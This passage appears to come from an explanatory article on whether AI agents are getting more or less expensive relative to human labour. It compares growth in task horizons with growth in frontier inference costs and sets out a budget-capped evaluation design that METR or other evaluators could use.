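Ord and his critics agree that inference costs matter only in relation to the work done, that the cost of a task at the frontier has risen, and that extra spending eventually brings diminishing returns. The LessWrong analyst accepts that the first AI systems with human-level intelligence may cost more than people, but expects cheap ones soon afterwards. Rein considered cost a minor concern for METR at the time of the interview, but he expects very long tasks to become expensive as models learn to make better use of extra computation.

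They disagree about whether the cost ratio at the horizon rises from one leading model to the next. It rises if the cost of a task at the horizon grows faster than the horizon itself. Horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019 (3.3-fold growth a year). The rough estimates given earlier suggest that the computing cost of a frontier task has grown 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year, which would mean that the cost ratio has fallen by 12–30% a year. The gap between the two growth rates is too small to rely on, given how uncertain the cost estimates are. Since 2024, horizons have doubled every three to four months (8- to 16-fold growth a year), so costs would have had to grow much faster than before for the ratio to rise. METR's run data show no sign that they did.

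To test this properly, METR or another evaluator would need to publish the actual dollar cost of every run, including failures, with separate figures for new input, stored input and output. The evaluator would also have to run old and new models with comparable scaffolds and cap spending at fixed percentages of the human cost, from perhaps 1% to 300%. Caps above 100% would test Cunningham's claim, because they could reveal tasks that an agent can do only for more than a person would cost.

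Each limit would need its own runs. METR (2026) points out that an agent that knows its budget may plan differently, so intermediate scores from one long run can't stand in for runs with a smaller budget from the start. The tasks would have to include many that take people more than 16 hours. Researchers would also need to measure how long people who know the work take, what they are paid, and what it costs to check and correct the agent's results.

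Ord would be right that agents are becoming more expensive relative to human labour if newer models reached longer horizons only at higher shares of the human cost. Horizons that grew just as fast at 3% of the human cost as at 100% would mean Greenblatt is right that agents are mostly doing larger tasks at the same relative cost.
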